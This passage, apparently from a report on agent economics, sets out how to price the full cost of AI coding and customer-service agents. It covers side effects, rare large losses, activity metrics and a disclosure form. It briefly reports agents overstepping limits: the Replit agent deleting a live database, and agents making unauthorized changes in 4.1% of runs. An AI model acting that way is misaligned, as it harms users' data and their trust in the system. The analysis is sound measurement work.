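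The data seemed to be gone for good on the day of the deletion, so a price set then would have been far too high. Setting the price at zero after the recovery would ignore Lemkin's time and Replit's repairs to its product, and so be too low. Anyone pricing an incident should therefore keep it open until the repair is finished, then record what each party spent.

### Pricing ordinary side effects

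For side effects that happen often enough to count, the price is a sum over the different types:

> Expected side-effect cost per task = sum over all types of frequency × (discovery + repair + loss)

Frequency is the number of incidents per task, including those in failed runs. Discovery is the time people spend tracing an incident and finding out what else it affected. Loss is the harm that remains after the repair, such as a cancelled order or a payment to a customer. Routine checks of every run belong under review, and undoing accepted work belongs under reversals, so that no cost is counted twice.

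The figures in this example are invented:

| Side effect | Per 1,000 tasks | Discovery | Repair | Loss | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray comment on an internal ticket | 40 | $2 | $1 | $0 | $0.12 |
| Unrequested invitation to a client | 10 | $5 | $15 | $30 | $0.50 |
| Deleted records, restored from a backup | 0.2 | $200 | $1,800 | $3,000 | $1.00 |

Side effects cost a total of $1.62 per task. The stray comments make up almost 80% of the incidents but only 7% of the cost. Deletions, which happen once in 5,000 tasks, account for 62% of the cost. If the firm counted side effects without pricing them, it would focus on the comments.

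The frequency of a side effect has to include incidents nobody noticed. If planted test cases show that the firm's checks catch half of all stray invitations, ten detected invitations mean about 20 went out. The firm should take these rates from its own logs, because SABENCH and VeriHarm-Bench use tasks chosen to provoke mistakes and would give rates that are too high.

### Rare and very large losses

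The formula becomes unreliable when an event is too rare to appear in the data. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that severe harms from harmless requests are rare and hard to catch with ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of destroying data worth $500,000. The true average cost is $5 per task. In a test of 1,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that no such event will occur and the estimated cost will be $0. If one does occur, the estimate will be $500 per task, 100 times the true cost.

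A test with no side effects also doesn't rule out a high average cost. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. For 1,000 clean runs, that is 0.3%, which at $500,000 per event allows an average cost of up to $1,500 per task. Lowering that limit to $5 would take 300,000 clean runs. Liu and Li say that confidence intervals on rare failures require at least 10,000 runs, far more than most benchmarks include.

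A firm can misjudge its risk even if it knows the average cost of side effects exactly. At 20,000 tasks a year, the expected cost in this example is $100,000. In most years the firm loses nothing, but each year it has an 18% chance of losing at least $500,000. A large company can treat that as a running cost, but a company with $300,000 in reserves could go bankrupt. For the smaller company, this agent is far more dangerous than one that reliably wastes $5 per task.

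An account should therefore report a risk separately from the money total in any of these cases:

- The data are too few to estimate the frequency within a useful range.
- One event could cost more than the person or firm affected can afford.
- The damage is permanent and has no agreed price, such as the exposure of medical records.

The separate entry should give the number of runs, the number of events, the upper limit on their frequency, the largest plausible loss and who would bear it. For the agent above, it might read: "The agent destroyed no data in 1,000 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 cases per 1,000 runs. One case could cost the customer $500,000."

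Limiting what an agent can reach is often easier than estimating how often it will cause harmful side effects. Replit's new default kept its agent out of live databases, which reduced the largest plausible loss even if the agent made as many mistakes as before. The drawbacks of such a barrier are also much easier to measure, because they are mostly setup time and the tasks the agent can no longer do alone.

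## Checking deployment metrics that count activity

Companies that use agents usually judge them by figures from their own operations, such as code changes merged, support tickets closed, calls that don't reach human staff or security flaws found. These deployment metrics cover real work, including the vague requests and awkward customers that benchmarks tend to leave out. But they mostly count steps in a process, without checking each result as a benchmark's grader does, so a ticket can count as closed even if the answer was useless.

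Deployment metrics also rarely include a control group. If a firm closes 40% more tickets after it introduces an agent, the agent may have caused the increase, but the firm may also have gained customers or released a faulty product that led to more complaints.

| What the company counts | What the count can leave out | A better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests or lines of code | Review, later fixes, code that nobody needs | Full cost per change still in use after 90 days |
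| Share of code written by AI | Time spent instructing the agent and checking its work | Human hours per accepted feature, with and without the agent |
| Tickets closed | Customers who come back or give up | Problems solved with no repeat contact within 30 days |
| Calls kept from human staff | Harder calls left for staff, customers who could not reach a person | Total service cost per solved problem, with some customers randomly sent to people first |
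| Security flaws found | False alarms, duplicates, the time of those who must fix them | Everyone's hours per confirmed flaw that is fully fixed |
| Share of cases automated | Contractors who do or finish the work | Paid human minutes per completed case |

Activity counts can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that rewrites a confusing help page may prevent hundreds of support tickets, but its count of closed tickets will fall.

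### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise.

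Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users. Better AI tools that reached everybody or something unrelated may have caused it, and the data can't separate the two.

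Even the 1.46 is uncertain. Two stricter methods give average adoption effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On the other hand, 36 of the 113 developers classed as never adopting AI, based on usage logs, had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. Counting them as non-users probably made the effect look smaller. The researchers also checked whether people had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

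The pull request count did not show what happened to review:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Claude Code tokens per developer per month | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

The company's total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company spent about $19 on tokens per pull request in April 2026, up from less than $2 in July 2025. At $60 an hour, $19 buys 19 minutes of an engineer's time, so the tokens could easily be worth the money. The $19 leaves out a second coding tool and all human time.

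The flat revert share is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that quality held up. When fewer people read the code, fewer may notice its faults. Reverts also come after merges, so their share looks low while output is growing. Suppose a team reverts 5% of its changes one month after merging them. If it merges 1,000 changes in one month and 1,300 in the next, the 50 reverts in the second month equal only 3.8% of that month's merges. As the open-source studies showed, developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it.

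Thinner review also occurs at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the rest. Wordier code would lower that rate even if reviewers were as attentive as before. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

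### From code to releases

A merged change is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gains reaches finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because an apparent non-user from the same year might have been using AI privately.

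| Output per developer | With AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

A firm that counted commits would report a rise of 180%, while one that counted releases would report 30%. The economists attribute the difference to the human work between stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. In their model, even an unlimited supply of free code could raise the output of the next stage only by a fixed factor:

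> Largest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when the amount of code first rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise that output by only 26% unless people also reviewed faster or AI took over the review.

The 180% increase is the sum of three separate estimates: 36% for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and 109% and 34% for two ways of using agents in 2025. No group of developers experienced the whole increase. The effect on releases was 29% for Claude Code, but close to zero for GitHub's own agent and OpenAI Codex.

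Releases are also an imperfect measure. Each release may now contain more improvements than before. The calculation also requires a developer's earlier release rate, so it excludes everyone who published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, including anyone AI helped to publish for the first time. Both problems could make the measured benefit too small. The study covers only public projects, and a company's internal tools may never have a formal release.

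Evaluators can also check activity counts against demand. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

The study by He and colleagues has no data on releases, so it can't show whether the company's customers received more, and the study by Demirer and colleagues has no data on wages or token bills. Controlled trials of developer time provide some of the missing evidence, though mostly for single tasks.

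### What Anthropic's code output implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research this represents. The simplest version of the argument treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

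> Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises eightfold, other work stays the same and β is one half, research output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. Kwa also tried versions in which code can replace other work more easily or less easily, and the answer stayed within about 3% of 2.83.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

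- Researchers spent half their time coding. With a β of 0.3, the same formula gives 1.9 times, and with 0.7 it gives 4.3.
- A line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for that would leave a 4.4-fold rise in code and roughly a doubling of research output.
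- People write code because it is useful. Kwa describes METR staff generating barely useful extras, such as a web page that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks.
- AI does nothing for the other half of the job. This one is pessimistic, and relaxing it raises the estimate.

Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree, according to the note. This is a reasonable estimate of output per researcher, but it doesn't include the cost of running the agents. In April 2026, Anthropic put the speedup of its overall AI progress at well under two times. That is compatible with Kwa's figure because overall progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output.

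The argument is much less informative about Anthropic's latest figure. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The simple formula gives 6.7 for a 45-fold increase. But Kwa's estimate was stable only because, by coincidence, the effects of easier and harder substitution nearly cancel when output rises about eightfold. At 45, the same range of assumptions gives results from 3.7 to 12.2. The lower end would also require engineers to code 550 times as fast, which suggests that many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

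According to the same filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A share like this is even harder to interpret. If an engineer still writes the same 100 lines by hand and an agent adds 900 lines of throwaway charts, AI has written 90% of the code without saving any work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which examined an earlier version of the claim, points out that the figure depends heavily on which code is counted.

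### Security flaws found and fixed

Some activity creates work for people outside the company that reports it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to search important software for security flaws. The company reports flaws in open-source projects to their maintainers, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
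|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside these totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Maintainers have fixed 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates would be unfair to Anthropic and the maintainers, because most candidates have never been reported to a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger and dashboard already disagreed in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity,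 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard.

Anthropic pays outside firms to check some findings first, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Those projects' maintainers then have to decide whether each flaw is real. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

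Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix, so it does not measure how many reports were useful.

Nobody has published how many hours maintainers spent on these reports. If answering each of the 3,635 acknowledged reports took one hour, maintainers have spent 5.8 hours per patched flaw, or about $350 at $60 an hour, not counting the time spent writing patches. A firm that counted only its own computing would miss this cost. The cost per patched flaw should fall as more patches arrive, since many reports are recent.

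The ledger also leaves out benefits. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of both sides' figures, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Fixing a single flaw in software that millions of people use may justify many hours of sorting reports. The objection to the headline count is that volunteers do much of this work and have no say in how many reports arrive.

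Having agents write the patches would not automatically solve this. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the security company 1Password, tested two leading models on repairing six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose complex flaws, so models may do better on simpler ones, but a count of patches written would still overstate the number of flaws fixed.

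### Resolution rates in customer service

A resolution rate is the share of customer enquiries that an agent settles without a human colleague. If the software counts a chat as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for a person, the rate will include people who gave up. The effect of a wrong answer then appears later, when the customer calls again or the company loses them.

A firm can measure the real saving by randomly sending some customers to people first. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 similar enquiries:

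| | Agent first | People first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's fee, at $0.50 each | $500 | $0 |
| Human handling | $1,800 (300 cases at $6) | $5,000 (1,000 cases at $5) |
| Repeat contacts within 30 days, at $8 each | $1,520 (190 cases) | $800 (100 cases) |
| Total | $3,820 | $5,800 |

The agent keeps 700 enquiries from reaching human staff. At $5 per enquiry, this appears to save $3,000 after the agent's fee. The true saving is $1,980, because the agent takes easy cases, which cost less than the average, and more customers come back. The agent is still clearly worth having, but the usual calculation overstates the saving by about 50%. If more customers gave up in one group than in the other, the comparison would also have to include the cost of losing them.

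#### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in a press release on 27 February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff and expected the assistant to improve profits by $40 million that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

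The fall in repeat enquiries is a better sign than a resolution rate because it measures whether answers worked. But the release described no control group. If the assistant took the simpler questions, its chats would have been shorter and led to fewer repeats even with equally good answers.

Time saved for customers is also different from labour saved. At 160 hours each a month, 700 people work 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. The 11 minutes must therefore have included waiting, or staff must have handled several chats at once. Multiplying the nine minutes saved by the number of chats would give 345,000 hours, about three times the labour that Klarna said it had replaced.

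In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna kept using its AI assistant, though many readers took the news as proof that it had failed. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

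Both statements can be true, because the assistant may save a great deal on routine questions while relying on it too heavily harms customers with difficult ones. Klarna would have to subtract the cost of the new recruits and of any lost customers to find the net saving, and it has not published a breakdown that allows this.

### Nate and the hidden workers

Even a high rate of solved problems is weak evidence of automation if people secretly do the work. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate let customers buy from any online shop with one tap, and Saniger had allegedly told investors that AI completed the purchases, with people needed only in unusual cases. The company raised more than $40 million. According to the indictment, the actual automation rate was effectively zero, and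 hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

These are allegations of deliberate deception, so the case can't show how common hidden labour is. But customers received what they had ordered, so Nate could have done well on tests of success rates, repeat contacts or even lasting results, none of which would have counted the contractors' wages. In a hypothetical example, if a contractor paid $5 an hour takes six minutes to complete a purchase, each purchase costs 50 cents in labour. A million purchases would then cost $500,000 in labour, which an investor would have expected to be close to zero.

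An investor or auditor can look for such labour by comparing payments to contractors with the number of completed cases, and by tracing a random sample of cases through the system's logs. The sample has to come from ordinary customers' orders, because a company can handle an order differently if it knows the order is a test.

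## A worked account, and which omissions matter most

Hidden labour is one of several costs that a published price can leave out. The example below adds up these costs for a single job. The figures are illustrative, with human time valued at $60 an hour.

A software team gives an agent 1,000 bugs, and the agent's repairs pass the tests on 600 of them. The report lists a cost of $2 per bug attempted, which comes to $2,000 in total, or $3.33 per pass. A person needs two and a half hours per bug, which costs $150, so the agent appears to be 45 times cheaper.

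### The account line by line

| Line | Calculation | 50% of passes accepted | 90% of passes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Three per bug at $2 each | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Briefing | 10 minutes per bug | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Review | 25 minutes for each of 600 passes | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Side effects | 20 incidents at $200 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Reversals | 5% of accepted repairs, at $100 each | $1,500 | $2,700 |
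| **Total** | | **$36,500** | **$37,700** |
| Accepted repairs | | 300 | 540 |
| Lasting repairs | Accepted minus reversed | 285 | 513 |
| **Cost per lasting repair** | | **$128** | **$73** |

The agent makes three attempts at each bug, but the headline figure includes the cost of only one. Reviewers read only the 600 repairs that pass the tests, which filter out the other 400 at almost no cost. The reviewers accept 300 repairs, 15 of which the team later has to undo.

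The $128 is 38 times the headline price, but still less than the cost of a human repair. If people's work needs the same briefing and review, a human repair costs $10 + $150 + $25 = $185.

The $128 is an average over this batch of bugs, so the team can't assume that more lasting repairs would cost the same. The agent may be unable to fix some of the 715 unfinished bugs, however much the team spends. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design AI chips, also includes failed attempts in its cost per accepted design. It cautions that this figure summarises past attempts, and that predicting the cost of future retries requires a model of how repeated attempts behave.

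### Handing the failures to people

The team still needs those 715 bugs fixed. The briefs already exist, so a person can fix each bug for $175, including review. That adds $125,125, bringing the cost of the whole workflow to $161,625. Having people do everything would cost $185,000, so the agent saves $23,375, or about 13%.

The 31% saving, from $185 to $128, applies only to the 285 bugs the agent finished. Over all 1,000 bugs, the saving is about 9%. Reusing the briefs for the other 715 bugs adds about 4%.

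The saving can also be calculated directly:

> Saving = lasting repairs × cost of handing one bug to a person − (attempts + review + side effects + reversals)

Here the agent saves 285 × $175 − $26,500 = $23,375. The cost of briefing cancels out because people need the same brief. With the other inputs unchanged, the agent stops saving money if reviewers accept fewer than about 26% of the passes.

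If reviewers accept 90% of the passes, only 487 bugs go to people. The workflow then costs $122,925 and saves about 34%. The pass rate and the price per attempt are the same in both cases, so the two cases look identical on a leaderboard that lists only those figures.

### Varying one input at a time

The next table starts from the account with 50% acceptance and changes one input at a time. The rows run from the largest effect on the saving to the smallest.

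| Input | In the account | Worse case | Saving | Better case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes that reviewers accept | 50% | 39% | 7% | 90% | 34% |
| Human labour per bug | $150 | $75 | 2% | $300 | 20% |
| Bugs on which the agent passes | 60% | 40% | 7% | 90% | 22% |
| Review per agent output | $25 | $36 | 9% | $10 | 18% |
| Accepted repairs later reversed | 5% | 14.5% | 8% | 0% | 15% |
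| Brief for the agent | $10 | $20 | 7% | $5 | 13% |
| Attempts per bug | $6 | $10.80 | 10% | $2 | 15% |
| Side effects per 1,000 bugs | 20 | 41 | 10% | 0 | 15% |

Several of the worse cases come from published findings:

- Maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).
- Review cost $86 per task in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, or 24% of the $361 that the human work cost. The same share of $150 is $36.
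- Devin's 14.5% was the highest revert rate that Kraishan found among five agents. The account's own 5% is close to the 4.5% of agents' merges that needed a verified fix in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.
- The median failed run used 2.2 times as many input tokens as the median completed run in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. If both unreported attempts failed at 2.2 times the price, the three would cost $10.80.
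- Agents made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which would be 41 per 1,000. Many of those changes would cost far less than $200 to put right.

The better cases are assumptions, as are all the figures for human labour, the pass rate and the brief.

Acceptance has a larger effect than the pass rate partly because every extra pass needs a review. Raising the pass rate from 60% to 90% or raising acceptance from 50% to 75% would each give about 428 lasting repairs. However, the higher acceptance rate gives a saving of 26% rather than 22%, because reviewers have 300 fewer outputs to read.

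The price of an attempt would have to rise almost fivefold, to about $9.80, before the saving disappeared. That could happen with a badly chosen setup. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, every failed run cost at least 4.7 times as much as a completed run on a scaffold without a client for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools.

Two costs the account omits could also change the result. Setup and upkeep at $6 per bug, as in the earlier example of a team that delegates 100 tasks a month, would reduce the saving to 9%. The account also assumes that good tests exist. If the team had to write them at $25 per bug, and would not have written them for human programmers, it would lose $1,625 by using the agent.

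### Ranking the omissions

An uncertain input is not necessarily the most misleading one to leave out. The next table compares the saving an account would show with and without each item. The first seven omissions make the agent look better, and the last four make it look worse.

| Item left out | Saving shown without it | Saving with it | Agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' rejections | 39% | 13% | Better |
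| Failures that people have to finish | 31% | 13% | Better |
| Review of the agent's work | 21% | 13% | Better |
| Briefing of the agent | 18% | 13% | Better |
| Reversals of the agent's work | 15% | 13% | Better |
| Extra attempts | 15% | 13% | Better |
| Side effects | 15% | 13% | Better |
| Briefing and review of human work | 4% | 13% | Worse |
| A chance to answer feedback | 13% | 20% | Worse |
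| Reversals of human work | 13% | 15% | Worse |
| A higher budget cap | 13% | 14% | Worse |

Rejections are the most important omission because they reduce the number of results over which the team spreads every other cost. Adding only rejections to the headline figure would raise it by only a few dollars, from $3.33 to $6.67. But in the full account, treating every pass as accepted lowers the cost per lasting repair from $128 to $67.

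Briefing is the second-largest item in the account but has little effect on the comparison if people need the same brief. Leaving it out for both sides raises the saving only from 12.6% to 13.4%. El-Ramly's cost model has a similar gap because it prices human review and rework by the hour but does not price planning separately. This gap matters only if agents need more planning than people do.

#### Omissions that count against agents

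A critic of agents can produce a misleading account as easily as a seller can. If the account includes every cost of using the agent but counts only $150 of labour for a human repair, the saving falls to 4%. The GDPval formula described earlier has a similar gap.

Counting human mistakes increases the agent's saving less than one might expect, because people also finish most of the bugs assigned to the agent. Suppose the team reverses 11.5% of human repairs, the rate in Kraishan's human sample, and each reversal costs $100 plus $175 to redo the work. A lasting human repair then costs $221 instead of $185, and the agent's saving rises to 15%.

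It matters more that the agent has no chance to respond to feedback. The account discards all 300 declined repairs, although some may need only a small correction. Suppose that for each one, the reviewer's comments cost $10, another attempt by the agent costs $2, and a second review costs $25. If half of the new versions are acceptable, the saving rises to 20%.

A person could correct the declined repairs instead. If each correction took 26 minutes, as METR's reviewers estimated, correcting and rechecking all 300 would cost $15,300, and the saving would be about 31%. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the saving depends heavily on what a team does with declined repairs. Assuming they all have to be redone from the start may be nearly as misleading as ignoring them.

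Raising the budget cap has a smaller effect. In AISI's software tests, a higher cap raised the pass rate by a quarter, which here would mean a rise from 60% to 75%. If the average attempt then cost $4 instead of $2, the saving would rise only to 14%, because most of the gain would be spent on attempts and review. With 90% acceptance, the same change would raise the saving from 34% to 40%.

#### A simulation of whole teams

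*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) reached a similar ranking by a different method. Herbold simulated two years of work by teams in which developers supervise agents that write, test and review code, then searched for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios. The total included wages, tokens and the cost of bugs that reach users.

Those bugs were the largest cost. The agents' ability affected the cost per feature more than the price of their tokens did. Teams with the weakest agents cost 7.6 times as much per feature as teams with the best ones, although the weakest agents' tokens cost 70% less. In one set of scenarios, the weakest agents' ability stayed the same but their tokens were 33 times as expensive, and the total cost per feature rose by only about a quarter.

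Teams with agents were cheaper than human-only teams in 71.6% of the scenarios that human teams could handle. The share was 98.8% with the best agents and 55.6% with the weakest at their normal price. Herbold also charged the human-only teams for their bugs, and assumed that a mid-level developer introduces bugs about four times as often as the best agents.

The simulation is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of any saving. Herbold used agents' SWE-bench Verified scores to estimate how often they introduce bugs, but those scores can miss faults that a maintainer would notice. Herbold calls the estimates optimistic and leaves a check against real projects to future work. The effect of token prices may also look small because the assumed cost of bugs is so large. Herbold prices a major bug at $25,000 even for a simple web application, based on an hour of downtime for a small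 or mid-sized business.

### When the order changes

The ranking above applies to short tasks, well-paid staff and mistakes that are cheap to undo. The order can differ for other kinds of work.

**Cheap automatic checking.** If a program could make the reviewers' decisions for 14 cents per output, review would cost $84 instead of $15,000 and the saving would rise to 21%. Attempts would then cost far more than review. The four AI critics in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) cost about 14 cents per attempt, but they comment on an agent's work so that the agent can revise it, rather than making the reviewers' decisions. Going from one critic to four raised accuracy on command-line tasks from 62.7% to 65.8%, and the total cost per attempt from $0.47 to $0.62.

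The critics may still save money. If the same improvement applied to the 1,000 bugs at an extra 15 cents each, the team would pay $150 for 31 more passes. After accounting for review and reversals, those passes would save it about $1,600. But a second round of criticism lowered one model's accuracy from 60.7% to 58.3%, so a team should test critics on its own tasks first. The team would still need people to decide which repairs to accept.

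Li, Gunawardena and Li note that failed attempts can become the largest cost when tasks are very long and the agent seldom succeeds. Suppose each job would take a person 14 hours and cost $840, and the agent makes three attempts at each job, at $40 per attempt. If only 10% of 1,000 jobs pass, reviewers accept half of those, and each review costs $140, the team gets about 48 lasting results. These save about $47,000 of human work, but the attempts alone cost $120,000.

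A team could limit this loss by trying a few jobs first, or by stopping attempts that are going badly. Some long jobs are also worth far more than the labour they replace. If an agent solves a problem that no available person could solve, the cost of human labour is not a sensible measure of the result's value.

Suppose human time costs $15 an hour instead of $60, and side effects and reversals also cost a quarter as much. Attempts still cost $6,000, which makes them the largest item in the account. The saving falls from 13% to 3%. Leaving out the extra attempts would now make the saving look like 12%, slightly higher than it would look if review were left out. Leaving out rejections would still be the most misleading.

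**Irreversible actions.** The $100 price for a reversal assumes that the team can undo a faulty repair before it does much harm. Herbold prices a major bug in a simple web application at $25,000, so one extra bug of that kind per 1,000 repairs would turn the $23,375 saving into a small loss. For a large business system the price is $300,000, more than the human cost of fixing all 1,000 bugs. Human programmers also cause such failures, so the account should count only the difference between the agent's failures and theirs. That difference could favour the agent, but a trial of 1,000 bugs is too small to measure it.

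## Reporting and auditing a full-cost claim

The bug-fixing agent in the last example had a published price of $3.33 per pass but a full cost of $128 per lasting repair. Readers can work out the full cost only if the publisher states what it counted. A one-page statement is enough, and it gives an auditor specific entries to check.

### A one-page disclosure

The form below describes the agent from the worked account, with some extra invented details. The last column marks what a small team should report even if it skips everything else.

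| Field | Entry | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | $128 per lasting repair; 285 lasting repairs from 1,000 bugs | Required |
| Cost boundary | All our own costs from the brief until 90 days after acceptance, except setup and test writing. Excludes customers' losses | Required |
| Task sample | All 1,000 bugs that users reported in May and June 2026 | Required |
| Model and scaffold | Model M, version of 20 April 2026, high reasoning effort; scaffold S, version 3.2 | Required |
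| Prices | Metered token prices on 1 June 2026, with cache discounts; human time at $60 an hour | Optional |
| Budget cap | $10 or 60 minutes per attempt; three attempts per bug | Required |
| All attempts | 3,000 attempts for $6,000; repairs for 600 bugs passed the tests | Required |
| Invalid runs | Crashes of the test machine only. We repeated 24 runs; the crashed ones cost another $48 | Optional |
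| Human time | Briefing 10,000 minutes, supervision 0, review 15,000, rework 0 (we discarded declined repairs) | Total only |
| Side effects | 20 incidents, $4,000. No destroyed data in 3,000 attempts, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious incidents only |
| Acceptance and follow-up | Maintainers accepted 300 repairs and reversed 15 within 90 days, for $1,500 | Required, for at least 30 days |
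| Human baseline | $185 per repair by our own engineers, with the same brief and review; we did not track reversals | Optional |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from $117 to $142 per lasting repair | Optional |

The required fields cover rejections, unfinished tasks, review and briefing, the omissions that distorted the saving most in the worked account. A small team can leave out the interval because readers can estimate it from the counts. With the same total cost, chance alone could produce from 257 to 313 lasting repairs, at $142 to $117 each. Errors in the time records would add to this uncertainty.

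The budget cap is a required field because it can determine the result. Li, Gunawardena and Li asked a local model to build simulated power converters. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, the model passed 1 of 48 runs and submitted the empty template in 26 of them. With the cap doubled, it passed 32 of 62.

A publisher that lacks a figure should write "not measured". A company that sells an agent rarely knows how long its customers spend reviewing its work, and entering zero would suggest that review is free. The public cost files for *ClawProBench* (2026), an agent benchmark, contain zero-cost placeholders, which readers could mistake for free runs.

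### What current formats require

Reporting formats from 2025 and 2026 cover the model and the test much better than the cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports accuracy and computing cost together, but many publications don't. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers on five fields: the benchmark's identity, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the papers on four older benchmarks without agents. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. The exact scores are uncertain because a single auditor scored each paper once, but a missing cost figure is easy to verify.

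Failed runs are also easy to leave out of a report. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the score. In 31 of 51 entries (one repository was split in two), the software dropped failures without a visible count, which can make an agent look better than it is. In 11, it included failures in the score, which can make an agent look worse if the test caused the failure.

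Masters and colleagues propose publishing the complete record of every run, along with a "drops manifest" that lists what the score left out. Outsiders can then apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the agent. In one of their examples, changing the definition of a pass lowered the success rate from 34.2% to 13.3%.

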